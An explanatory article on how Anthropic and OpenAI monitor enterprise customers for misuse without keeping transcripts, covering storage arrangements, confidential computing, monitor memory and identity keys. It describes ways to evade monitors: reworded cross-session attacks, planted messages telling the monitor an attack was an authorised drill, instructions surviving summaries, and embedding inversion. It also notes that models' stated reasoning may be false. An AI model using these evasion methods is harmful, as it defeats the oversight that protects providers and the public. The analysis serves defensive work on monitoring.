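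By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't change. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a service that lets eligible customers receive these log entries. Each entry gives the time, the message's identifier, the department of the person who read it and one of a fixed set of reasons, such as a safety review. It doesn't name the employee, and it can take two business days to arrive. In a beta version, the customer can also verify on its own computers that Anthropic has not altered or removed earlier entries. This check can't detect access that Anthropic's tools never recorded. Automated checks don't create access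 entries, so an empty log indicates that no person read the messages, but software may have read all of them.

Customers can also encrypt the record with a key held in their own cloud account, which lets them audit how Anthropic uses the key and withdraw access, according to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*. If Anthropic preserves content beyond the normal period for an investigation, it re-encrypts that copy outside the customer's key, so withdrawing the key no longer blocks access to it. The customer gets a log entry when this happens.

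### Objections to the rule, and two alternatives

Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular but considered it essential. In a risk report that Axios quotes, the company wrote that the rule could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not adopt it.

Most of the enterprises Anthropic consulted understood the security argument, but many objected to Anthropic storing their data. When another company holds sensitive data, they have to notify clients, sign new contracts and go through more audits. They also objected to Anthropic's staff reviewing the data, because many firms operate under rules about who may see privileged legal material or reports on drug safety, and their own staff already have the necessary training and clearance. A bank that fully trusted Anthropic's servers could therefore still object to an Anthropic employee reading a flagged conversation.

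OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. It agreed that a monitor needs to see more than one interaction, but argued that compulsory storage by the provider conflicts with many organisations' security duties and with their promises to clients. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that The Wall Street Journal interpreted the preview as an attempt to win Anthropic's unhappy customers.

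Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September, after talks with more than 100 customers. It also had commercial reasons to give way, since businesses bring in most of its revenue and it was preparing to go public, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Bloomberg had reported in August that Anthropic was working on such a system, so OpenAI's preview may not have prompted EFS.

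The public beta of EFS opened on 23 November. In the meantime, Anthropic gave eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It therefore went up to twelve weeks without a record it had called essential, at least for customers it had approved. It apparently judged the risk from those customers acceptable for a while. The June rule still applies to subscribers outside the enterprise programme.

### From request to alert at Anthropic

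Suppose a thief steals a bank's API key and uses it to run an agent that searches other companies' networks for weaknesses. Each request carries the bank's key, so it appears to come from the bank's staff.

EFS leaves Anthropic's real-time safeguards in place, so they check the request first, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). The system then writes an encrypted record to cloud storage that the bank rents, such as an Amazon S3 account. The record can include the prompt, the response and the model's reasoning. Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* reports that Anthropic promptly deletes its temporary copies. The bank controls the encryption keys, the access rules and the audit log.

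Automated software then reads a rolling window of the most recent records. It looks for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. Metz reports, based on an interview with Anthropic's Jon Turow, that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software in "occasional 15-minute scans". This could mean that each scan takes 15 minutes or that it covers 15 minutes of traffic. On Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the checks, and the data stays within its environment.

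If the thief's requests form a suspicious pattern, the software creates a Safety Case, an alert that lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. Help Net Security reports that the alert contains neither prompts nor responses, and that the bank can feed it into the system its security team already uses for other alarms. Anthropic receives an alert too, but can't open the transcripts. The bank's staff investigate, cancel the stolen key and report back to Anthropic.

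Customers may have trouble investigating a flagged conversation. The Safety Case contains no conversation text, and Exame reports that the customer's staff can't read the stored record directly because Anthropic seals it in a protected format. Unless Anthropic gives them another way to open a flagged transcript, they need their own copy of the conversation, filed under the same identifier. A company that chose ZDR to avoid having logs anywhere would then have to keep two sets of them.

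The customer can use its report to Anthropic to explain legitimate work, such as a security test that the bank itself ordered. The September announcement does not describe a separate appeal against a Safety Case.

EFS also limits which services a customer can use. On Anthropic's own platform, it covers requests to the Messages API, the basic service for sending text to Claude. Under EFS, Anthropic refuses new batch jobs and does not run sessions on Managed Agents, its service for hosting agents. Customers can still use agents, but they have to run the agent program themselves.

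The documentation doesn't exempt EFS from Anthropic's right to keep flagged sessions for up to two years. If that right applies to EFS, Anthropic could keep the conversations that the customer most wants to review privately. That would contradict the descriptions of the beta, according to which neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners hold a copy once the data has reached the customer's storage.

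### From request to alert at OpenAI

If the bank used OpenAI under ZDR with Private Safety Processing, the same request would first go through OpenAI's existing checks on single interactions. The content would then go into storage that the bank controls, which OpenAI requires customers to set up. An automated system would read related interactions together.

When a check finds a risk, the bank receives the full alert, and OpenAI sees only the category and severity. OpenAI uses these to decide whether to act against the account. The bank investigates using the information in its own systems.

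To appeal, the bank can send OpenAI the relevant content. A customer may therefore have to disclose the prompts it was using the arrangement to protect. A law firm might be unable to do that, even if the conversation would immediately clear the firm. Its best alternative may be to describe the work in general terms and hope that OpenAI believes it.

OpenAI also reserves the right to impose two stricter arrangements on specific customers for specific models after written notice. Under Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, formerly called "Eyes Off", OpenAI stores content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages. Its staff don't read the logs unless the law requires it. OpenAI may keep only flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review, so the history can have gaps. In August the company said it was developing storage on its own servers under keys that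 the customer controls. Its API documentation doesn't specify who holds the keys to the Private Retention logs.

Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep flagged content and have staff read it, but only in cases of severe risk. Private Retention doesn't have this condition.

| Arrangement | Where the content is | Who can read flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | With Anthropic or the cloud company | Approved reviewers at Anthropic, for data it holds |
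| Anthropic's EFS | In the customer's cloud account | The customer's staff, from their own logs |
| OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | With OpenAI, encrypted | No OpenAI staff, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | With OpenAI, flagged content only | OpenAI staff |

In August, Gogia described Anthropic and OpenAI as disagreeing about evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. EFS has since brought Anthropic close to OpenAI's position for eligible customers. OpenAI can still fall back on Safety Retention when an alert without content is not enough.

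### How software can read what staff cannot

Encryption protects the record while it is stored, but a program has to decrypt the text to look for patterns in it. On an ordinary server, an administrator could then copy the text from memory. A rule against this protects the customer only if every administrator follows it.

Neither OpenAI's preview nor Anthropic's September announcement explains how the automated reviewer keeps the decrypted text away from staff. Confidential computing is one technique that could do this. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds private infrastructure, argues in the abstract of the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that this and related techniques can support strong safety checks without routine human access.

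Confidential computing relies on a trusted execution environment, an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. *How Confidential Computing Works* explains that the processor encrypts this area's memory, so even an administrator with full control of the operating system sees only scrambled data. The program inside can still read the text normally.

The customer still needs to know which program is inside. Remote attestation answers this question, typically in four steps:

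1. When the protected area starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Changing even one line of the software would produce a different fingerprint.
2. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key that belongs to the chip.
3. The customer's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the version the customer has approved.
4. If both are correct, the service releases the decryption key to the protected area.

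The bank could approve a version of the monitor that reads conversations and outputs only alerts. If an engineer added a line of code that saved the prompts to a file, the monitor's fingerprint would change and the bank's service would withhold the key.

Modern monitors are often language models, which run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover those chips too. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source system that does this with Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs, which anyone can buy. It attests both chips and keeps a tamper-proof log of the software. The system is designed for running language models privately in general, but a monitor could use the same kind of system.

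Even when the monitor is protected, the provider's servers under ordinary ZDR still process the prompt in readable form when the main model answers it. OpenAI is running early tests of private inference, which would hide the text from the company during that step too.

### What the customer still has to trust

Attestation shows which program is running but not whether it is safe, so someone has to inspect the code and confirm that it outputs only alerts. Apple publishes the software of its private cloud for this purpose. A provider has more reason to keep a misuse monitor secret, since the code could reveal what the monitor looks for. The provider could instead let an independent auditor inspect the code under a confidentiality agreement, but customers would then have to trust the auditor.

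Restricting alerts to a small set of fixed signals limits the damage if the inspection misses something. Suppose scans run every 15 minutes and each returns one of 32 signals, including "nothing found". Each signal carries at most five bits (2⁵ = 32), so a day's 96 scans could carry at most 480 bits, or about 60 characters of plain text. A malicious monitor could therefore leak only a short sentence a day through the content of its signals. Adding a free-text explanation to each alert would make the provider's job easier but remove most of this protection.

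Software updates are also difficult because every new version has a new fingerprint, which the customer has to approve or let somebody else approve. If a new kind of attack appears, the provider will want to update the monitor at once, before a bank's review board has met. Tetali lists updates among the open challenges, along with appeals, incidents and where the trusted part of the system ends. Incidents are hard to investigate because engineers can't simply look at the conversation on which the monitor failed.

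The customer also relies on the chip's maker and on the software around the protected area. According to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed Private Processing, Meta's system for running AI on private data, and found a flaw that could have let a malicious server identify users by giving each one a different encryption key. The flaw was in how the system handed out keys, so a sound protected area would not have been enough to prevent such an attack. Apple guards against this by publishing its keys in a public log, where anyone can see if users receive different ones.

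When OpenAI announced its preview, The Next Web pointed out that outsiders could not yet check the company's central claim that the system finds patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading the conversations. Gogia thinks the architecture is entirely workable and verification is the hard part. A technical paper can help customers judge a design, but they need attestation or an independent audit to know whether the servers follow it.

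### How far back the monitor looks

Under EFS, customers using Mythos-class models still have to keep prompts and responses for 30 days. Each scan may cover a shorter period. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic has not disclosed the length of the rolling window that the scans use.

The length of a monitor's window can determine whether it detects a campaign. If the monitor needs four related requests to recognise a pattern, and they arrive once a week, any 30-day window contains enough of them but a seven-day window contains only one. A customer that doesn't know the length can't tell which slow patterns the monitor would miss, so it can't decide what its own security team should look for.

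Publishing the window's length would help an attacker plan around it. Anthropic could instead tell customers privately, or let an auditor confirm that the window is long enough to detect the threats it is meant to catch. Each scan could also save a short summary or score for the next one, so that the monitor could use information from earlier scans without rereading the whole record.

### When the customer is the problem

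Alerting the customer works well if the culprit is a thief or a dishonest employee, but badly if the company itself is misusing the model, because the company then learns that its misuse has been detected. It can report a false alarm. An honest bank whose security testers had set off the monitor would report the same thing, and the provider can't read the transcripts to distinguish the two cases.

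Both companies still receive their own signal, and OpenAI can act on it without the customer's agreement. They also choose who is eligible for these arrangements, and the checks on single requests continue. If one customer keeps producing severe alerts, OpenAI can impose Safety Retention for the models concerned and have people read what its classifiers flag from then on. But OpenAI gives written notice first, so a guilty customer would have time to change its behaviour.

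These replies are strongest for large, established companies, which have more to lose from a ban, and weaker for a small company that passed the eligibility check and then changed owners. The provider would have to either ban that company based on a category and a severity score or wait for better evidence, which it might never get. When most flags are false, as they were in the 2025 test of user histories by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, a ban based on one flag would usually punish an honest customer.

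A customer that holds the record could also delete it or withdraw the key. The sealed format should make it hard to edit one incriminating message unnoticed, but it can't prevent deletion. A provider could respond by blocking the model whenever records are missing. Similarly, under Anthropic's 30-day rule, its API already rejects requests to Fable 5 from organisations that have not turned on the required retention.

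### Alerts that nobody reads

The arrangement also moves work to the customer. Help Net Security observes that under EFS, the customer's security team has to staff the queue of alerts. Gogia says that ZDR in OpenAI's system likewise moves the burden of investigating rather than removing it.

Many customers asked for their own staff to review flags because their staff know the business and are legally allowed to see the material. A bank's analyst can find out in one phone call whether a colleague had permission to test a server, while an outside reviewer might spend an hour guessing from the transcript.

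But the customers who helped Anthropic design EFS were mostly large companies, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Such banks have security teams on duty around the clock. A twenty-person startup may have one engineer who looks at alerts when there is time. Even if the monitor flags a stolen key on Saturday, the thief can keep using it until the engineer reads the alert on Tuesday.

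Connecting alerts to the customer's existing security software helps only if somebody watches that software. Safety Cases include a status, so if Anthropic's metadata covers it, Anthropic could see which cases are still open and remind the customer or limit the account. The published descriptions don't specify whether Anthropic will do this, or how quickly a customer has to respond.

### Patterns that span several customers

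OpenAI and Anthropic both want their monitors to detect misuse that involves several accounts. This is straightforward when the accounts all belong to one company's employees, because their sessions are in the same storage.

Detecting a campaign spread across several accounts is much harder when the accounts belong to different customers, each with its own storage and keys. Neither company's announcement describes a way to compare the content of different customers' records. The provider can compare alerts, and alerts for the same category of harm at nine customers in one week would deserve attention. But if a campaign leaves too little evidence at any one customer to trigger an alert, the provider would have no alerts to compare.

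Eligibility rules reduce this gap. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic described used thousands of fraudulent accounts, which would be unlikely to qualify for EFS. The provider can still compare accounts that have ordinary retention. The more serious case is a thief who steals keys from several approved companies and could spread the work among them.

Confidential computing is a possible solution. Several customers could release their records to the same protected area, where a monitor would compare them without revealing any customer's text to the others or to the provider. An alert to one customer could still reveal that something similar had happened at another. Each customer would have to agree to take part, and they would all have to agree on what to release, since a bank that would never share its transcripts with a competitor's monitor might share scores or short summaries.

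## What to store: full transcripts, summaries, scores or selected fragments

Whoever holds a monitor's record also has to decide what to store in it. Full transcripts are useful because nobody knows in advance which details will matter, but a monitor may read a shorter record more reliably, and a thief would gain less from it.

In experiments on single sessions, full history improved detection when sessions were short, but some models lost track of the details in long ones. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested monitors on agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns and found that the effect of length depends on the model. Two of its seven monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session results did not predict this drop.

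### One session in five forms

Suppose a user asks a firm's bookkeeping agent to pay this month's invoice from a printing company. The agent takes four steps:

1. It opens the invoice, which is for £4,800.
2. It reads an email, apparently from the printer, with new bank details.
3. It changes the printer's details in the accounts system.
4. It pays the invoice.

The monitor flags none of this. Six weeks later the firm discovers that a fraudster wrote the email. The monitor's operator writes a new rule that flags any payment to bank details the agent changed in the same session. The operator then wants to know which past sessions contain such a payment. The table shows what five kinds of record might contain.

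| Form of record | What the monitor stored | Can the operator apply the new rule? | What a thief would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Every message, tool call and result | Yes | Everything, including the bank details |
| Running summary | "The agent found a printer's invoice and paid £4,800." | Only if the summary mentions the change | The kind of supplier and the amount |
| Scores | 0.05, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | No | Which steps looked suspicious |
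| Embeddings | Four lists of numbers | Only roughly | The subject, and perhaps the wording |
| Selected fragments | The email and the change of details | No, because the payment is missing | The most sensitive lines |

The summary fails because the model that wrote it followed the old rules and left out a step they did not cover. The scores leave out even more. They show that step 3 looked slightly odd but not why, and if the operator replaces the scoring model, old and new scores may no longer be comparable.

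With embeddings, the operator can search for sessions that resemble this one. The results would also include sessions in which honest suppliers changed banks, and nobody could tell those from the frauds without the text. The fragments come closest to being enough, but they include only the two most suspicious steps. The new rule also needs the payment, which the selection dropped because it looked ordinary.

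Scores reveal the least about what people wrote, but a list of accounts that a provider suspects of weapons research would do harm even without the text of their conversations.

Monitors often combine these forms. The ledger that helped with long sessions is a summary limited to facts. The cross-account monitor by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues stores text fragments alongside the embeddings of its clusters.

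### A test of the full log against selected fragments

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compares two of these forms directly. Its benchmark, CSTM-Bench, covers 26 types of attack spread over several sessions, such as collecting credentials a few at a time. Each scenario gives the agent one of seven roles with a written policy, and activity counts as an attack if it breaks that policy. A customer-support agent, for example, must never reveal internal systems.

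The benchmark has two sets of 54 scenarios. Each set contains 26 attacks (one of each type), 14 scenarios of ordinary work and 14 harmless lookalikes, such as a long run of routine approvals that ends with one more request. An attack scenario typically has about two dozen sessions, most of them harmless.

The second set is a harder version of the first. A stronger model reworded the user's messages in sessions that a single-session judge had flagged, but kept concrete details such as file paths and web addresses. After the rewording, the judge flagged no individual session in 12 of the 26 attacks. (The paper also gives this number as 14, but its results table supports 12.) Both sets use the same harmless scenarios.

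Three readers, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged the scenarios. The first read each session separately and flagged the scenario if any session looked bad. The second read all the user's messages from every session in order. The third read at most 50 fragments.

To choose the fragments, the system first has a language model write example sentences that comply with the agent's policy. It computes their embeddings and from these a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how they vary. For each new message with embedding x, it then computes a surprise score s and a weight w:

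s(x) = ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

w(x) = max(0, s(x) − τ)

The score increases with a message's distance from the compliant examples, and it increases fastest in directions where those examples vary little. The threshold τ is set so that 90% of the examples score below it. The system drops any message with a weight of zero and stores the others verbatim. If it has more than 50 messages, it merges the closest pair. The reader receives the stored texts, sorted by weight, but not the embeddings.

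| Reader | Attacks caught, first set | Attacks caught, second set | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Up to 50 fragments | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The single-session judge's perfect result on the first set is less impressive because the judge also flagged 12 of the 28 harmless scenarios.

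### Why the full log did worse on the second set

The full-log reader's recall fell from 88% to 50%, even though every log in both sets fit within the model's context window. The longest log in the first set filled only about 15% of it.

Azarafrooz gives two explanations. The first is that the reworded messages described the work as authorised, and the reader tended to treat that as true even though the suspicious file paths and addresses were still in the log. The second is dilution, meaning that most of the log now looked like approved routine work, so a few odd sessions no longer stood out. In six attacks, the single-session judge still flagged at least one session, while the full-log reader raised no alarm even though its log included the same session.

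More history made the monitor worse in those six attacks. It helped in five others, where no single session looked wrong but the full-log reader could detect the same tools, users or files recurring across sessions. Raising an alarm whenever either of these two readers did would have caught 19 attacks, as many as the fragment reader caught, but would also have flagged at least 9 of the 14 lookalikes.

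The limit of 50 probably contributed little to the fragment reader's advantage. According to the paper's counts, no attack in the first set has more than 40 messages, so the limit should never have forced the system to merge anything. The surprise threshold selected what to keep. The result supports removing messages that plainly comply with the policy, but it doesn't show how small a monitor's memory can be. The fragment reader also had a prompt written for its kind of input, and Azarafrooz leaves open how much that contributed.

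The sample is small. In the second set, the fragment reader caught seven attacks that the full-log reader missed, and the full-log reader caught one that the fragment reader missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The conversations are synthetic, every reader and the rewriting model came from Anthropic's Claude family, and nobody tuned the prompts. Azarafrooz works at a security company, Intrinsec AI, and the paper withholds the results of a commercial fragment selector tested on the same data. The paper describes its figures as directional.

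### Why the order of fragments matters

A monitor that checks every new message sends nearly the same fragments to a language model again and again. The model's calculations for each word depend only on the text up to that point, so if two prompts begin identically, the model can reuse its calculations for the shared beginning.

Azarafrooz therefore puts the instructions first, then the fragments, then the new message. The model can reuse its calculations for the first 40 fragments if a new one enters at position 41. If the new one enters at position 1, the others move down and the model has to process them again, although their wording hasn't changed.

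On average, only 44% of the fragment list kept its place from one check to the next. Sorting by weight causes some of this reordering, because a very suspicious message goes to the top and moves the others down. Adding new fragments at the end would keep the order stable until the system had to remove one.

This measure makes up 30% of CSTM-Bench's combined score, and the full-log reader automatically gets full marks on it because it has no list to reorder. As a result, the full-log reader has the higher combined score on both sets, even though it catches fewer attacks and raises more false alarms.

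### Summaries of summaries

A summary can describe a pattern that appears in no single fragment. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) explains how Anthropic used summaries to monitor the tool that lets Claude operate a computer. Someone who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. If a classifier gives each click a low score, the scores don't distinguish the two.

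In Anthropic's method, a model first condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a few hundred tokens about the user's intent and any real-world results. A second pass over hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, produces a report that describes the overall pattern, rates the potential harm and cites particular interactions. A reviewer who agrees that the report suggests a violation then checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample is a useful safeguard because the model that wrote the report also chose the citations.

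Anthropic's staff compared a varied set of first-stage summaries with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether an interaction was harmful. If the same error rate applied elsewhere, about 12 of the summaries in a report based on 300 would be too inaccurate for this purpose. Reports on overall patterns are harder to test, although the team found them highly reliable in practice.

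The method also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions had not specifically listed. A classifier trained on a fixed set of harms might have missed them. But a reviewer can use the citations to check an accusation only until the provider deletes the originals.

Anthropic applies the same access rules to the summaries as to the conversations. At the time of publication, the company was extending the method to advanced cyber capabilities and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

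### Clio and its privacy thresholds

Hierarchical summarisation usually examines one user in depth, whereas Anthropic's Clio surveys many users at once (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. Clio turns the answers into embeddings and groups them with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each answer to the nearest of k centres and moves each centre to the average of its group. A model then gives each group a title and a short description.

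When Anthropic uses Clio for research, four measures protect users:

1. The model leaves private details out of its answer about each conversation.
2. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or too few conversations.
3. The model leaves private details out of the group descriptions.
4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals something private.

In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the final groups.

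For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the second and fourth measures, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results to accounts. The change makes sense because a minimum number of accounts would hide a campaign run from only a few, but it means the audit's reassuring result doesn't apply to Clio as a safety monitor.

Clio found a network of accounts that generated search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts and removed them for coordinated abuse. Clio also showed that Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful. Clio only detects patterns across many conversations, so it can't find a single extreme case. Anthropic did not act automatically on the groups of conversations Clio produced.

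The company has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports on three outside research groups that used it to study about 250,000 conversations each. The groups could not read the conversations behind a category, so errors were hard to catch.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes two such errors. Group descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", and if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even where there is none. A provider that stored only the answers to such questions would accumulate records of problems that never occurred. Anthropic recommends allowing "nothing notable" as an answer.

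Researchers disagree about how well the thresholds protect privacy. A team from Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from the published groups and failed, though it linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a stronger attacker, who could add chats to the data. They ran their own copy of Clio on synthetic medical conversations mixed with real public ones. An attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of possible diseases, could learn the disease in up to 65% of cases, with almost no wrong answers. The automated privacy check missed major leaks. Fewer conversations were vulnerable when the system analysed more of them.

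Anthropic considers an attack with planted chats possible but impractical, because the chats would have to be selected at random from a huge volume of traffic, and Anthropic publishes a study's dates only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know about a study in advance, and that the audit did not account for them. The dispute matters less for a safety monitor that never publishes its groups, as long as access stays limited.

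### Recovering text from embeddings

Stored embeddings are not anonymous, because the original text can often be recovered from them even though a person can't read them. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that guesses the text, then repeatedly compares the guess's embedding with the stored one and corrects the guess. The program recovered 92% of 32-token texts (about 25 words) exactly, and 89% of the full names in short excerpts from clinical notes.

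Longer texts are harder to recover from their embeddings. With an OpenAI embedding model, exact recovery fell from 61% for texts of about 32 tokens to 8% for texts of about 81 tokens. A single embedding of a long session would probably reveal its subject and some of its vocabulary. But a monitor that embeds every message separately stores embeddings of many short texts, which are the easiest to recover.

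Morris and colleagues also found that adding a small amount of random noise to the embeddings cut the reconstruction score to 13% of its original value and made searches only about 2% worse. Later attacks may be harder to stop. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) notes that the earlier method handles noise poorly and presents one that works on any embedding model without separate training. On emails from the energy company Enron, it recovered sensitive information at a rate above 80%. *ALGEN* (2025) needs only a few sample texts with their embeddings, whereas earlier methods needed between 100,000 and 5 million.

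The weakness persists in OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the embedding model that Azarafrooz's fragment selector uses. Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted the 2023 method to this model in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*. For texts of 60 to 80 characters, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

Short pieces of code were harder to reconstruct. This is mildly reassuring for agent monitoring, since tool calls often consist of code and commands, but Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure whether passwords or names inside the code could be recovered. They recommend that companies assess the risk and control access to stored embeddings. Morris and colleagues would take the same precautions with embeddings as with the original text.

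### Tool calls, results and stated reasoning

A provider that keeps text still has to decide which parts of an agent's session to record. Tool calls are the most direct evidence of what the agent did. In the bookkeeping session, the third call shows whose bank details the agent changed and what it changed them to.

The tool results show whether each action worked and what information the agent had at the time. If the email isn't stored, the agent appears to have changed the details unprompted. But results can be very long, and they often contain data about people who never used the service, such as the printer's other customers.

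The agent's stated reasoning can help distinguish a mistake from bad intent. For example, a note that the printer has moved to a new bank suggests that the email deceived the agent. But a model doesn't have to write down why it acts, and what it writes may be incomplete or false. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A record that relied mainly on stated reasoning would therefore be a poor long-term choice.

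A provider can store material that its monitor doesn't read. Claude Code's auto mode hides tool results and the agent's messages from its classifier, for good reasons, but an investigator may need both later. A provider could store every tool call in full, with a short extract of each result and a digital fingerprint of the rest. If a result was an email and the customer still had a copy, an investigator could use the fingerprint to check whether anyone had altered it.

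### Text aimed at the monitor

If a language model reads the stored text, there is also a risk that the text contains instructions to the monitor. CSTM-Bench includes attacks in which messages from separate sessions look harmless on their own but form such an instruction when the log joins them. Other attacks end with a message that claims everything was an authorised drill and asks the monitor to drop the alarm.

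The benchmark counts the attack as missed if the monitor obeys the message. An honest security tester might send the same message, and the text alone doesn't distinguish the tester from an attacker. The operator needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as a test that the customer registered in advance.

Azarafrooz argues that the fragment reader avoids the first problem because it never reads the joined log. The paper doesn't measure this separately. There is reason to doubt it, because the selector keeps the original wording of the messages that differ most from the agent's normal work, and a message addressed to the monitor could easily be one of them.

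Summarising doesn't reliably remove instructions either. In the test by Annamalai and colleagues, instructions in some of the planted chats survived Clio's first summary and influenced the model that wrote the group description. Anthropic keeps the exact prompt of its hierarchical summariser secret to reduce the risk of attacks on it.

A stored score can't contain an instruction, but an instruction in the scored text may have influenced it. A monitor can limit this influence by scoring each message when it arrives, before later messages can comment on it, and by not letting later text lower a stored score. This also prevents an honest user's explanation from lowering the score, so a human reviewer has to be able to correct it.

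## Which identity a history should be attached to

The monitor has to store every record under an identity key and use the same key to retrieve it. The key determines whose past activity counts against whom. It might stand for a person, a company, an agent or a single conversation, and in many deployments the provider can identify only some of these.

### From the customer to the outside tool

Suppose an online shop handles customer support with an agent that runs on a commercial model. A customer logs in and reports a missing parcel. The shop's application sends the message to the model provider with the shop's API key. The agent passes the search for the parcel to a subagent (a second agent that does part of the job), which queries the delivery company's tracking system. Each of these steps uses a different identifier.

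| Link | Usual identifier | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer to shop | Login, email address, IP address | The shop |
| Shop to provider | API key, plus an end-user ID if the shop adds one | The shop and the provider |
| Agent to subagent | An internal agent or thread ID | The shop, and the provider if the request includes it |
| Subagent to delivery company | An access token issued to the shop | The shop and the delivery company |

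*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that an API token usually identifies a user or device at one service, so it can't be used to follow an agent from one service to the next.

Other companies can also sit between the end user and the model provider. Vercel runs a gateway that connects developers to many providers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* says the gateway forwards the developer's ID for the end user to whichever provider answers the request. AWS's *Feature support* explains that access to Amazon's version of the Claude platform belongs to AWS users or roles. Several people or programs can use the same role.

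Even a conversation can be hard to recognise. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that can automatically stop a misbehaving agent's conversation, but only if the requests preserve context in certain ways, such as through OpenAI's compaction. For other requests to the Responses service, the system can send an alert but doesn't stop the conversation. It doesn't cover Chat Completions.

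### Ten thousand people behind one key

Now suppose the shop has 10,000 customers who use the support agent, all through one API key. Each sends about five requests a day, except for one who sends 25. Twenty of that customer's requests are attempts to get help with phishing emails. Those 20 make up 0.04% of the key's traffic but 80% of the customer's.

| Question | Provider with only the key | Provider with end-user IDs | Shop |
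|---|---|---|---|
| Which requests came from the same customer? | Only those in a recognisable conversation | Yes, if the IDs are reliable | Yes |
| Who is the customer? | Only if the text reveals it | Only if the text reveals it | Usually, from the login and orders |
| Does this person misuse other companies' applications? | No | Only if the IDs match across companies | No |
| Whom can it block? | One request or the whole shop | The customer | The customer |

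Keeping a running score for the key also works poorly. If 1% of the shop's customers cause a false alarm of 0.5 each week, the shop's total rises by 50 a week, far above the 1.2 at which the provider acted in the earlier example of account scores. The provider could set a much higher threshold for large customers like the shop, but then it could no longer distinguish the phishing attempts from the false alarms.

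The shop can phone the customer or look up the order, but it sees the provider's classifier scores only if the provider shares them. A good investigation may therefore need both companies and an ID that both can recognise.

### End-user IDs

OpenAI's version of this ID is the `safety_identifier` field, which replaced the earlier `user` field, according to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*. The developer sends the same string with every request from the same person. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the field for products with individual users but doesn't require it. For someone who hasn't logged in, the developer can instead send a session ID, which links requests within a visit but not across visits.

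According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, OpenAI may first delay its answer to the person behind such an ID while it runs more checks. If it is highly confident of a violation, it can block the ID, currently for risky activity in biology or chemistry. It can't yet unblock an individual ID, and it tells developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. A developer that considers a block mistaken therefore has no clear way to restore the user's access.

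Anthropic has a similar optional field, `user_id`, which it may use to help detect abuse. It is also testing user profiles, in which a platform that builds on Claude can supply a customer's country, sign-up date and hashes of the name and email address. Anthropic doesn't verify these details, according to its *List User Profiles*. A profile can also represent a company to which the platform resells Claude, as *Create User Profile* explains. Whether a profile represents a person or a company matters because a company may have thousands of users.

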